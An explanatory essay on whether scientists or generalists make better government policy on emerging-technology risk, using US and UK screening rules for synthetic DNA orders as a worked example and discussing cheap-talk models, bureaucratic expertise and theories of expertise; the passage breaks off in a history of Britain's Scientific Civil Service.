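# Scientists and generalists in government policy on emerging-technology risk

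## What the question means and why it matters for risk

Science and technology policy is the part of government that decides which research gets public money, which experiments need permission and which new products people may sell or use. It also covers the use of scientific knowledge in other decisions, such as how to respond to an epidemic. British officials call these two kinds of work "policy for science" and "science for policy". Government Science and Engineering's *GSE Professional Categories*, a guide to scientific jobs in the UK civil service, lists both as work for officials with a scientific understanding.

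Emerging technologies are those whose uses and harms are still uncertain when governments first make rules for them. Atomic energy was one in the 1940s, genetic engineering was one in the 1970s, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one now. Some of the people who make the rules trained in science or engineering, and others in law, politics or administration. Whether this mix matters is an old dispute in public administration. The dispute matters for risky technologies because a rule based on a misunderstanding of the technology can fail to prevent harm, and so can a technically sound rule that nobody can enforce.

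### How policy changes a risk

Research funding affects which technologies are developed, and which defences against them. In October 2026 the UK government committed £100 million to a non-profit AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development. OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million in computing, model access and support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Funders can also refuse to support research. Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the main US funder of medical research, defended a new White House policy in July 2026 by arguing that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

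Laboratory rules and licensing control who may do the work and how. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive must give permission for activities involving genetic modification, and anyone keeping certain animal pathogens needs a licence. Export controls impose similar restrictions at the border. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) describes the Australia Group, in which 42 states and the European Union coordinate their lists of controlled pathogens and toxins.

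Technical standards define what "safe" or "adequate" means in practice, and testing shows whether a product meets them. Both can matter a great deal without being law. Emergency powers let a government act sooner than ordinary procedures allow, and they can loosen rules as well as tighten them. In December 2020, for example, the US drug regulator used such a power to allow the first Covid-19 vaccines to be used before full approval.

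A different person makes the decision under each of these methods, from a grant manager to a laboratory inspector to a minister. This is one reason the question "who makes the policy?" rarely has a single answer.

### A worked example: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order a gene instead of extracting it from a living thing. They send its sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, which each stand for one nucleotide, to a company that builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories build the molecules themselves with machines called benchtop synthesizers. Vaccine researchers order DNA from these companies, and someone who wanted a dangerous virus might do the same. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

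Suppliers screen an order before the customer receives the molecule. The supplier establishes who the customer is, then compares the sequence with a database of known sequences to see whether it comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If it appears to, staff ask what the customer wants it for, and they report the order if the answers worry them. Under the DSIT guidance, British suppliers should collect a name, an address, a statement of purpose and at least one further item, such as a publication record or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. They should ask for an update at least every 18 months.

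American companies started before their government did. Epstein and colleagues add that the industry acted partly so that any later federal requirements would be well-reasoned. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and a revision in 2023. In April 2024 the White House science office released OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement, NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, notes in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

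When NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027, recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers on an official list. To be listed, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for research institutions, treats the move to outside verification as the main change. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

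Britain has no equivalent. Users must notify the Home Office before keeping genetic material from pathogens on a counter-terrorism list, but no law obliges companies that sell DNA to screen orders. Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the government was still monitoring uptake of its voluntary guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August ministers were considering legislation, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The same article reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had chosen to disband the technology department, which had written the guidance.

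#### The technical choices

Any screening rule must define a match. British guidance recommends a method called "best match", in which software takes each stretch of 50 nucleotides in the order and finds the most similar sequence in the database. It does the same for the protein fragments the DNA could encode, 16 amino acids at a time. Cells read DNA three letters at a time and can start at any of three positions on either strand, so the software tries six translations. If the closest match to a stretch belongs to a controlled pathogen, and no uncontrolled organism shares that sequence, the software flags the order.

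Suppose a stretch of DNA shares 47 of its 50 letters with a harmless soil bacterium and 46 with the anthrax bacterium. It passes screening, but it would be flagged if the numbers were reversed. The method is meant to reduce false alarms, because dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes, but a difference of one or two letters can decide the result.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main association of DNA suppliers, preferred to have a person look through the complete list of similar sequences and judge the danger, instead of using best match. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts the disagreement. In 2010, US health officials acknowledged the scientific criticism of best match, but replied that it would be hard to write clear, consistent criteria for when an order should go to a human reviewer. This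 was a reasonable administrative concern, because a regulator has to be able to tell whether a company has complied. So even the most technical choice in the policy depended partly on a consideration that a biology degree does not teach.

A database that lists only controlled organisms misses harmful sequences from other sources. The health department (HHS) therefore recommended in its revised guidance, *SynNA Guidance 2023* (2023), that screening move towards covering every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that AI tools that design sequences to evade detection could soon make list-based screening obsolete.

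#### The political choices

Sequence analysis cannot determine whether gene synthesis screening should be compulsory, or for whom. The US policy binds only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal money. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, described in the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, would cover every company that sells to American customers.

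A supplier that screens bears a cost that a careless competitor avoids, which helps to explain why large American suppliers have endorsed a rule for the whole market. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a universal requirement would put suppliers on an equal footing and spread the fixed costs. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a rule might entrench big firms, which can absorb compliance costs that small ones cannot. These writers and NTI all favour compulsory screening, so their confidence that the benefits exceed the costs deserves some caution. Public bodies bear costs too. NIST must do its new work subject to available funding. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects a heavy burden on university biosafety officers, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of the policy.

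Some choices are both technical and political. The 2024 framework would have started at 200 nucleotides and come down to 50; NSTM-6 has settled on 50. Esvelt objects that a determined person could still assemble something dangerous from shorter pieces bought from several suppliers. How feasible that is, a molecular biologist can say. How many false alarms and delayed experiments a country should accept in order to prevent it is a matter of values. (AI rules contain a similar hybrid, in thresholds based on the computing power that went into training a model.)

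### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments that regulate an emerging technology face a timing problem, which the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could cheaply change how it develops, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories and customers have formed habits around the product, so change is slow and expensive.

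The 2010 American guidance on DNA synthesis addressed double-stranded DNA, but the market then shifted towards shorter fragments, which weakened the guidance's effect. NSTM-6 requires new benchtop synthesis machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, but according to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy these older machines back.

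Governments may benefit from addressing emerging technologies earlier, but early attention can also be wasted. In *Identifying the Science and Technology Dimensions of Emerging Public Policy Issues*, Parker, Acland and colleagues (2014) suggest that Britain's quarrel over genetically modified crops might have been less bitter if public discussion had begun sooner. But they also describe ScienceHorizons, a British programme of public discussion that took up issues so early that it was hard to show any link between the discussions and later policy.

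Collingridge advised governments to favour decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. The drawback is that a careless government can also easily undo good decisions. NSTM-6, for example, is an executive policy, due for review at least every four years, and officials can revise it without a vote in Congress. NTI counts this as a weakness because a future administration could remove the safeguards.

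The dilemma explains why officials' backgrounds might matter more here than in, say, pensions policy. Someone who knows the science may see a harm coming sooner, but the later obstacles are largely commercial and legal, and years in a laboratory don't obviously prepare an official for those. Both points are guesses that need testing.

### Specialists, generalists and people who are neither

A specialist is an official, adviser or politician with training or work experience in the science or engineering at issue. A generalist is one whose skill is in government, law or administration and who moves between subjects. Who counts as a specialist depends on the subject, so a marine biologist is a specialist on fish stocks but not on encryption.

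Official labels do not always follow this usage. Government Science and Engineering sorts its members into deep specialists, specialists, affiliates and generalists. Its "generalists" all have qualifications in science or engineering, though they do not necessarily use them from day to day. British figures for "generalists" taken from that scheme would therefore count people trained in science or engineering.

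The phrase "scientific background" conflates four things, and a person can have some without the others. A science degree shows that somebody once studied a subject to a certain level. Research experience, which includes running experiments and watching some of them fail, gives a person a better sense of how uncertain a published result is. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject a policy is about, however the person acquired it, and people acquire much of it on the job. The fourth is skill in government work, such as drafting a rule that survives in court or getting another ministry to agree to it. Britain treats policy work as a distinct profession, partly because this skill takes time to learn.

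A physicist with a degree and eight years of research on how metals behave at low temperature might join a ministry to write AI rules. She can follow the mathematics in a technical paper faster than most of her colleagues. But when she starts, she may know nothing about how companies train and release AI models or how a bill becomes law. By the definition above, she is not yet a specialist, although any survey of degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) will count her as a scientist.

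Suppose a lawyer has worked in a biosafety office for ten years. He has no science degree and has never run an experiment, but he knows which pathogens are on which list, what inspectors find, and which forms laboratories fill in carelessly. The same survey will classify him as a non-scientist, although he is hardly a generalist after a decade on one subject and has more domain knowledge than a newly qualified biologist.

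Comparing officials by degree can be misleading. Suppose that, in many pairs of officials, a lawyer who knows the technology writes better rules than a physicist who doesn't. A researcher who compares them by degree will report that scientists do worse, when in fact knowledge of the subject helps. The researcher could also wrongly credit science degrees. If officials who have them do better, the cause might be the degree, their research, or the longer time they spent in technical posts.

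Some public officials are also working scientists. Parker and colleagues brought 55 people to a workshop in Cambridge in 2013 to list emerging policy issues. Eighteen came from the public sector, and nine of those were active scientists. The organisers drew on a database of people already interested in science and policy, so the proportion can't be generalised to government as a whole.

### Where in the process a person can act

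A person can shape policy by setting the agenda, drafting the policy, making the decision or carrying it out. Setting the agenda means getting a government to take up a problem, and outsiders can do it. Scientists did much of this for DNA screening. In 2006 an expert advisory board told the US government to focus on the point where customers order DNA. In June 2026 life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed a public call for mandatory screening, published in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

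Mehta and Hopkins explain the timing with a theory from the political scientist John Kingdon, who held that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. As evidence they count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. The 18 include letters, reports and bills that never passed, and none is an act of Congress, so the count shows a real rise in attention. It also suggests a limit to what experts can do at this stage, since two decades of expert concern did not by themselves produce a law.

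Drafting turns an intention into text and gives definitions their content. Whoever has the authority, such as a president, minister or legislature, makes the decision. In technical fields, specialists may have the most say in carrying out a policy. The White House decided that federally funded researchers must buy from screened suppliers, but NSTM-6 leaves the screening standards, the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm that identifies them to NIST, so staff at that standards agency will largely decide what screening means. NIST will also test the screening systems by trying to get past them.

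The same person can hold different roles in the policy process. Patrick Vallance, who answered the parliamentary question about screening, is a physician who ran research at the drug company GSK and then served as the UK government's chief scientific adviser. As adviser he could recommend policy, while as a minister he shares in deciding it. His scientific training was the same in both posts, so a study that records only training will miss this important difference in power.

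### What the evidence has to answer

Two separate questions follow. The first is who has influence. Counting scientists in government is a start, but a scientist with a senior title can still see the important papers only after the decision, while a junior official who writes a rule's definitions may shape that rule for years. Evidence of influence has to show that some decision would have been different without the person.

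The other question is whether a scientific background improves the results. Raw comparisons between governments are little help in answering it. Britain kept its guidance on DNA screening voluntary while a former chief scientific adviser answered for it in Parliament, and the United States adopted a stricter rule. This doesn't show that scientists make laxer rules, because the two governments also differ in their legal powers, the size of their markets and how much research money they can withhold. Comparisons between individual officials have a similar weakness, known as a selection effect. Scientists who leave the laboratory for government may differ from other people in ambition, patience or political outlook, and those traits could produce the difference that researchers credit to scientific training.

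The answer also depends on what counts as a better result. Screening is meant to prevent an attack, but if no attack comes, the policy may have worked or there may have been nobody to stop. Researchers therefore have to rely on more immediate measures, such as how many dangerous test orders a supplier catches, how many harmless ones it holds up, and how many laboratories comply. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another, so people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether the rule was good.

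## Theories of when specialist knowledge helps and when it does not

The usual argument for giving specialists more say over risky technologies has three premises:

1. Specialists judge technical claims more accurately than generalists do.
2. They ask better questions.
3. They depend less on interested parties for their information.

Defenders of the argument conclude that giving specialists more influence over policy improves it. All three premises are plausible, but none is true of every scientist on every subject.

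### The case for specialists

Suppose a software company tells a ministry that its product catches 99% of dangerous DNA orders. A molecular biologist would ask which orders the company used in the test. If they were all exact copies of sequences from listed pathogens, the ministry can infer little from the figure about whether the product would catch a customer who alters a sequence or splits it between suppliers. A generalist could ask the same question, but only after someone had explained that customers can do this.

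A biologist does well on biological questions because she knows the subject. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialisms, and that the contrary belief has often been "misleading and damaging". By this standard, a chemist is no better placed than any other citizen to assess a claim about encryption. That seems a little too strict. Anyone who has run experiments knows some of the ways a test can make a product look better than it is, and part of that knowledge should carry over from one science to another, though how much needs to be measured.

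The second premise is that specialists notice omissions that generalists miss. An official who has never heard of benchtop synthesizers will not ask whether a rule for DNA suppliers covers them, and the manufacturers have little reason to bring it up. Defenders of generalists reply that specialists stop noticing what their field takes for granted, so it may take an outsider to ask why a laboratory needs to keep a certain virus at all. This is a fair point, but the outsider still needs someone who can judge the answer.

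A ministry without technical staff depends on outsiders for information. While a technology is new, most of the people who understand it work for firms that sell it or laboratories that want money to study it. Brian Collins, a former chief scientific adviser to two British departments, describes a related problem in the essay collection *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall* (Doubleday and Wilsdon, 2013). He believes that British government has been losing engineering expertise since about 1960, partly because it hands the execution of policy to agencies and private companies. The people who design a policy then have no good way to find out whether anyone can carry it out. This is one insider's testimony, and his profession would benefit if government rebuilt that expertise. But he also says that officials mostly sought his advice and were glad to have it, so a grievance against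 the civil service is unlikely to explain his view.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Better technical judgement improves a policy only if poor judgement was the problem and somebody acts on the better judgement. Geoff Mulgan, another contributor to the collection, warns that an eminent scientist dropped into a department may achieve very little.

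### The case for generalists

The most familiar objection to relying on specialists is that policy involves trade-offs between values, which science does not settle. If a biologist making a technical recommendation decides how many delayed experiments are worth one prevented attack, she takes that choice away from politicians, whom voters can remove.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, gives reasons to doubt that the work can be neatly divided between specialists who estimate the consequences and ministers who weigh them. In her essay for Doubleday and Wilsdon, she argues that advisers give too much weight to what they know or could find out, and too little to what lies outside their view. They therefore tend to prefer measurable facts about nature to evidence about how people behave, which is harder to gather. They may also regard some questions as outside their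 remit, such as who will monitor a technology once it is on sale and who will pay if it does harm, although the public reasonably expects somebody to have thought about them. If Jasanoff is right, advisers make some of the value judgements before their advice reaches the minister.

This objection is a good reason to scrutinize advisers but a weak reason not to employ scientists, because generalists frame problems too. A lawyer who receives the DNA file may treat it as a question about legal powers and overlook the older machines already in laboratories. Jasanoff herself wants people who study science advice to join the regulatory agencies and advisory committees, which would add another kind of specialist, and she does not ask for fewer experts.

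Another objection is that specialists see only one part of the problem. America's Future's *Policy Generalists Make Better Leaders*, a careers essay by the policy analyst Jameson Taylor, uses the example of transport spending, where the specialist keeps studying how to build good roads while the generalist asks what larger purpose the roads serve. Taylor is a generalist and offers no evidence beyond his own career, but the worry is reasonable. A microbiologist who designs a strict screening rule may not consider that customers could order from abroad.

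However, this may be an argument for a wider range of specialists. In 2013 Cary Cooper and Stephen Anderson of the Academy of Social Sciences complained that none of Britain's roughly 20 departmental chief scientific advisers was a social scientist. They asked for a chief social scientist, not for more generalists. Somebody still has to combine what the economist, the microbiologist and the customs officer know, and the case for generalists is stronger here. Mulgan thinks that even a scientific adviser should mainly be a broker, as skilled at translating and combining other people's knowledge as at any science.

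The objection about shared interests is harder to answer. A virologist who regulates virology may have trained with the people she inspects, and may hope to work with them again. She may sincerely believe, as most of them do, that research should usually go ahead. (Some critics of AI policy similarly complain that it defers too much to technologists.)

Specialists do not always favour their own field. Life scientists, for example, were among those who called in 2026 for compulsory DNA screening. Generalists can also be biased, because those who cannot check what a company tells them may absorb its bias. But neither point shows that specialists are unbiased, and a minister may have to choose between an accurate but biased adviser and an impartial one who is wrong more often.

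### How much bias is worth tolerating?

In an example with invented numbers, a minister must either restrict or allow a new technology that has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. Allowing a dangerous technology causes a loss of 4, restricting a safe one causes a loss of 1, and a correct decision causes no loss. The minister has one adviser and always follows the adviser's recommendation.

The generalist judges correctly 70% of the time, whether or not the technology is dangerous. If the probability of danger is 0.3, he misses a danger with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and recommends a needless restriction with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The specialist is right 90% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each error by the loss it causes gives the expected losses.

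| Adviser | Missed dangers | Needless restrictions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 | 0.21 × 1 = 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Unbiased specialist | 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 | 0.07 × 1 = 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Specialist who withholds a share *b* of warnings | 0.12 + 1.08*b* | 0.07 − 0.07*b* | 0.19 + 1.01*b* |

In the last row, *b* is the share of her warnings that a specialist withholds. An honest specialist gives a correct warning with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so withholding adds 0.27*b* to the probability of a missed danger and 4 × 0.27*b* = 1.08*b* to the expected loss. It also prevents some false alarms, which reduces the expected loss by 0.07*b*. The net increase in expected loss is 1.01*b*.

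The two advisers are equally good when 0.19 + 1.01*b* = 0.57, which gives *b* ≈ 0.38. So a specialist who suppresses a third of her warnings still serves this minister better than an honest generalist.

The minister can tolerate a surprising amount of bias in the specialist, but how much depends heavily on the numbers. If the generalist is right 80% of the time, his loss falls to 0.38 and the break-even share halves to about 0.19. If the loss from a missed danger is 10 instead of 4, the generalist's loss becomes 1.11, which is worse than the 0.70 the minister would lose by restricting everything without advice. An honest specialist is still worth consulting, with a loss of 0.37, but she becomes worse than a blanket restriction once she withholds about one warning in eight. Choosing 4 or 10 is a value judgement, so the choice of adviser also depends partly on values.

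The direction of the bias matters too, because with these losses alarmism does about half as much damage as complacency. If the specialist is an alarmist who warns about a share *e* of the technologies she privately thinks safe, her expected loss is 0.19 + 0.51*e*, which does not reach the generalist's 0.57 until *e* is about 0.75.

In the example, the generalist is unbiased and never consults a specialist. There are only two options, and every restriction works as intended, so skill in writing enforceable rules makes no difference. The least realistic assumption may be that the minister knows how accurate each adviser is. Advisers on an emerging technology have no long record of past judgements to check, and all the specialists in a field can make the same mistake.

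The minister is also strangely willing to take his specialist's silence as reassurance. If he knew that she withheld more than half her warnings, he would restrict the technology even when she said nothing. Economists have studied how advice changes when the listener reasons this way.

### Why biased advisers give vague advice

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Economists call it "cheap talk" because the adviser can send any message, true or false, without a direct penalty. A game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out a simple version that is easy to adapt to regulation.

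Suppose the right strictness for a rule is a number between 0 (no rule) and 1 (a complete ban). The adviser knows the number. The minister considers every value equally likely and wants to set the rule at the right one. The adviser always wants a rule 0.1 stricter than that, and the minister knows this.

The adviser can't credibly give an exact figure here. If the minister believed whatever figure he heard, the adviser would add 0.1 to the true figure. The minister would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add 0.2, and soon the figures would be meaningless.

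An adviser can still have reason to tell the truth if her advice is vague. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The minister then chooses the middle of the range she names, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right answer is exactly 0.3, she would like him to choose 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so she has no reason to prefer either word. If the right answer is lower than 0.3, she does better by saying "low", and if it is higher, by saying "high". She therefore names the correct range, but the minister doesn't learn where in that range the right answer lies.

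In general, the dividing line is at one half minus twice the bias. When the bias reaches 0.25, the line reaches zero and the minister learns nothing. An adviser with a smaller bias can use more categories. Each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so three categories fit only if the bias is below one twelfth. The results are mirrored for an adviser who wants laxer rules. Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes this form under much more general conditions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in one of the proofs, and the theorem still holds.

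When a specialist's bias is small, a minister may do better to let her decide than to ask for her advice. The minister's loss here is the square of the distance between the rule he gets and the rule he wants. The average loss is about 0.083 with no advice and about 0.031 when she tells him only "low" or "high". If he lets her decide, the rule is always 0.1 away from the one he wants, so the loss is 0.01.

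This assumes that the specialist already knows the answer. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to investigate. An expert who will make the decision herself investigates only what serves her own purposes, but one who has to persuade someone else may investigate what is useful to both of them. In those cases, asking the expert for advice works better than letting her decide.

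*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) poses a more serious challenge. In the simple model, a minister who learned the adviser's favourite rule could subtract 0.1 to find his own. Real decisions are rarely that simple. For example, a patient who learns which treatment his doctor prefers still doesn't know which one he would choose if he knew as much as the doctor. The paper shows that in some complicated situations an adviser can recommend exactly what she wants, and the decision maker may rationally accept it despite knowing she is biased, because the recommendation reveals too little about the alternatives for him to improve on it. The result is then the same as if the adviser had full authority. In other complicated situations, the recommendation reveals enough about the alternatives for the decision maker to pick a different one.

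Rules for emerging technologies look more like the doctor's case than like a single scale from 0 to 1. If so, a minister cannot detect bias by looking for vague advice, because biased advice may be precise.

A minister can consult several advisers. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds an advantage in doing so when the advisers' biases are small and run in opposite directions. Another option is to have advisers disclose their interests. Chung and Harbaugh tested a related model in the laboratory and found that decision makers partly discounted recommendations from experts they knew to be biased. When decision makers were unsure who was biased, biased experts lied more, and honest experts sometimes recommended the opposite of what a biased expert would want, to be believed. Telling people about experts' incentives can improve communication, but it does not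 guarantee honest advice.

### Why officials bother to become experts

In all but one of these models, the adviser knows the subject from the start. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) ask why an official would bother to learn it. They mean knowledge useful mainly within the job, such as how an agency's records work or what a particular policy has done. Such knowledge takes a lot of effort to acquire, and other employers will pay little for it.

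Their model has two types of official. "Zealots" care about what the policy achieves, while "slackers" care only about pay. The legislature cannot tell them apart, cannot pay bonuses for expertise, and offers lower wages in the second period than officials could earn elsewhere. It can, however, offer discretion, the freedom to choose the policy within limits.

Here is a simplified illustration. Learning the subject costs an official 5 units of effort. Being able to make informed policy is worth 3 units per period to a zealot. Staying for a second period means giving up 0.5 in pay. A zealot who expects to lose her job after one period won't learn, because she would pay 5 to gain 3. If she can stay with probability *p*, her gain is 3 + 2.5*p*, which exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 0.8. Now let the legislature give experienced experts more discretion, so that the second period is worth 4.5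 to her. Her gain becomes 3 + 4*p*, and a probability above 0.5 is enough. A slacker gets nothing from discretion, so he never learns and leaves for the better-paid job. (The illustration ignores the possibility that a zealot's replacement would learn the subject instead.)

Gailmard and Patty find only two stable outcomes. In the first, which they compare to a regime of clerks, officials have no discretion, learn nothing and soon leave. In the second, zealots learn, stay and use their discretion to pull policy towards their own views. Neither outcome produces the expert who faithfully carries out whatever elected politicians want, a traditional ideal of civil service reformers, unless officials and politicians already want the same thing.

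Officials are likely to be clerks when their jobs are insecure, their pay is far below what they could earn elsewhere, learning takes a great deal of effort, or they disagree strongly with politicians. They are also likely to be clerks when nearly every official is a zealot, because each can leave the hard work to others. Where the effects of a policy are easy to predict, the legislature has little reason to want experts. The effects of policies on emerging technologies are very hard to predict, so according to this theory, secure, trusted officials should be most valuable there.

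The model's incentives are realistic, but its claim that expertise must be political depends heavily on the kinds of people it includes. It leaves out people who enjoy mastering a subject and do not much mind which way the policy goes. Most people who have worked in a large organisation have met someone like that, and a civil service that recruited enough of them could have neutral experts.

The theory also has little bearing on science degrees, because officials usually earn those before they join and can take them elsewhere. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that an agency needs quite different rules on pay and promotion when private employers value what its officials learn. Companies will pay for the skill an official gains in testing AI models, but mostly not for knowledge of a ministry's past licensing decisions.

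The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how an expert named Uhler came to run the US Steamboat Inspection Service at a time when politicians handed out government jobs to their supporters, and concludes that political influence does not necessarily drive out expertise. His appointment does not contradict Gailmard and Patty's argument about knowledge that people acquire in office, because a person can learn about steamboats without working for the government.

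Politicians who distrust their officials can also learn the subject themselves. In an earlier model from Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (2001), legislators who disagree more with officials become more expert and delegate less.

### Talking about a science without practising it

In all these models, a person either has knowledge or lacks it. Collins and Evans instead distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the science, from interactional expertise, the ability only to discuss it competently with those who do it. Collins himself is an example of someone with interactional expertise. According to a review of their later book in American Scientist, he spent so long studying physicists who search for gravitational waves that he can pass for an expert in conversation, although he cannot perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

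Collins and Evans take their main case from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. Government scientists understood radioactivity, while the farmers knew how sheep and rainwater moved about the hills and had kept flocks near a nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans conclude that both groups had contributory expertise and that good advice required combining the two. It would have been enough for the scientists to learn to talk with the farmers, without the farmers learning physics, but the scientists were reluctant to do so.

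This is encouraging for generalists, since a lawyer with ten years in a biosafety office may know all the science his job requires. But he learned it through long contact with people in the field, so an official who changes subject every two years may never learn as much.

Collins and Evans have a third category, "referred expertise", for people like the physicist who moves from studying cold metals to working on AI rules. The leader of a large scientific project cannot do most of the work she supervises, but she knows what such work involves because she once did original work in a related science. In *Expertise revisited I* (2016), they are unsure whether project managers rely on this or on interactional expertise, and suggest that it hardly matters. It matters a great deal for government, because if good managers need referred expertise, the senior officials in charge of technical policy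 should once have been scientists or engineers, whereas if interactional expertise is enough, a career official with the time and patience to acquire it will do.

Critics have raised two main objections to these categories. *On interactional expertise* argues that Collins makes the concept less useful by putting activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. This is a problem for anyone trying to measure interactional expertise, since a person can sound fluent in a subject and still misjudge it. Jasanoff's reply, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), questions the attempt to identify the relevant experts in advance, because who counts as an expert depends on how the problem is framed, and the public has a legitimate interest in disputing that framing. In Cumbria, the farmers seemed irrelevant as long as officials treated the problem as only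 a question about radiation.

### Four roles for a scientist

A scientist who knows the subject still has to decide what to do with the knowledge. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, distinguishes four roles, and DNA screening can illustrate each of them:

- A *pure scientist* publishes research on how to assemble genes and takes no interest in how governments use it.
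- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions, such as whether someone could build a certain virus from pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides.
- An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, usually to one option, for example by campaigning for compulsory screening.
- An *honest broker of policy alternatives* sets out the available options, perhaps adding some that nobody had considered, and leaves the choice to the minister.

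The roles reflect different views of democracy as well as of science. According to a review of Pielke's book in American Scientist, the advocate role fits a view of politics as competition between interest groups, in which scientists take sides like everyone else. The broker role fits a view in which experts clarify the choices and others make them.

Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which a scientist presents a political preference as if it followed from the science. This is a more precise form of the values objection. If a biologist tells a minister that science requires compulsory screening, she hides her own judgement that the danger justifies the cost, which the minister is entitled to decide for himself. If she gives that judgement as her reason for recommending compulsory screening, he can argue with it.

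Honest brokers must choose which options to list, and Jasanoff's worries about framing apply to that choice. Pielke accepts that one person can rarely do the job, since everyone has biases and gaps in their relevant knowledge, so he recommends committees. Lu's result about opposite biases suggests that the members should also disagree with each other, because a committee of scientists with the same slant may be no better as a broker than any one of them.

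### Predictions that the evidence can test

Taken together, these theories make predictions about officials and politicians that researchers could check.

- *Knowledge of the subject should matter more than a degree.* If Collins and Evans are right, officials with long experience of a subject should judge claims about it nearly as well as trained scientists do. Scientists working outside their own field should do no better than other educated people. If they do clearly better, research training is worth more than Collins and Evans allow.
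- *Expertise should depend on secure jobs and real discretion.* Officials should know less about their subject where politicians can easily remove them or leave them nothing to decide. The most knowledgeable officials should also have the strongest policy views. An agency full of experts with no strong views would count against Gailmard and Patty.
- *Shared aims should make advice more useful.* Crawford and Sobel's model implies that ministers learn more from advisers who want roughly what they want. On complicated subjects, Aybas and Callander's model allows ministers to follow precise advice even from people they know to be biased.
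- *Specialists from a regulated field should be more lenient, if shared interests are the main problem.* To test this, a researcher would have to compare officials who handle similar cases, because agencies may give their specialists the hardest ones.
- *Specialists should help most where the facts are uncertain and mistakes are expensive.* They should help least where people agree on the facts and disagree about values. If scientists in office increase research budgets but make no better technical decisions than their colleagues, their preferences explain the difference better than their knowledge does.

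## How many scientists civil services employ, and in which posts

Few governments publish good figures on how many specialists they employ and what jobs they do, which makes it harder to test whether specialists improve policy. The United States and South Korea record what their officials studied, but Britain mostly records the job an official holds, and British estimates for a single year can differ by a factor of two.

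### Britain's Scientific Civil Service

During the Second World War the British government hired scientists under improvised arrangements. In 1945 it formalised these by creating the Scientific Civil Service, which had three classes of staff: scientific officers, experimental officers and assistant experimental officers. The classes made it hard for scientists to move into other kinds of work.

In 1968 a committee under Lord Fulton reported on the whole civil service. It concluded that many scientists and engineers were "not given the responsibility or authority they deserve", according to *The future of the Civil Service* (2013), the Government Office for Science's review of the scientific profession in government. Fulton wanted specialists to have more policy and management posts, and training for them, and recommended abolishing the classes so that people could move between posts.

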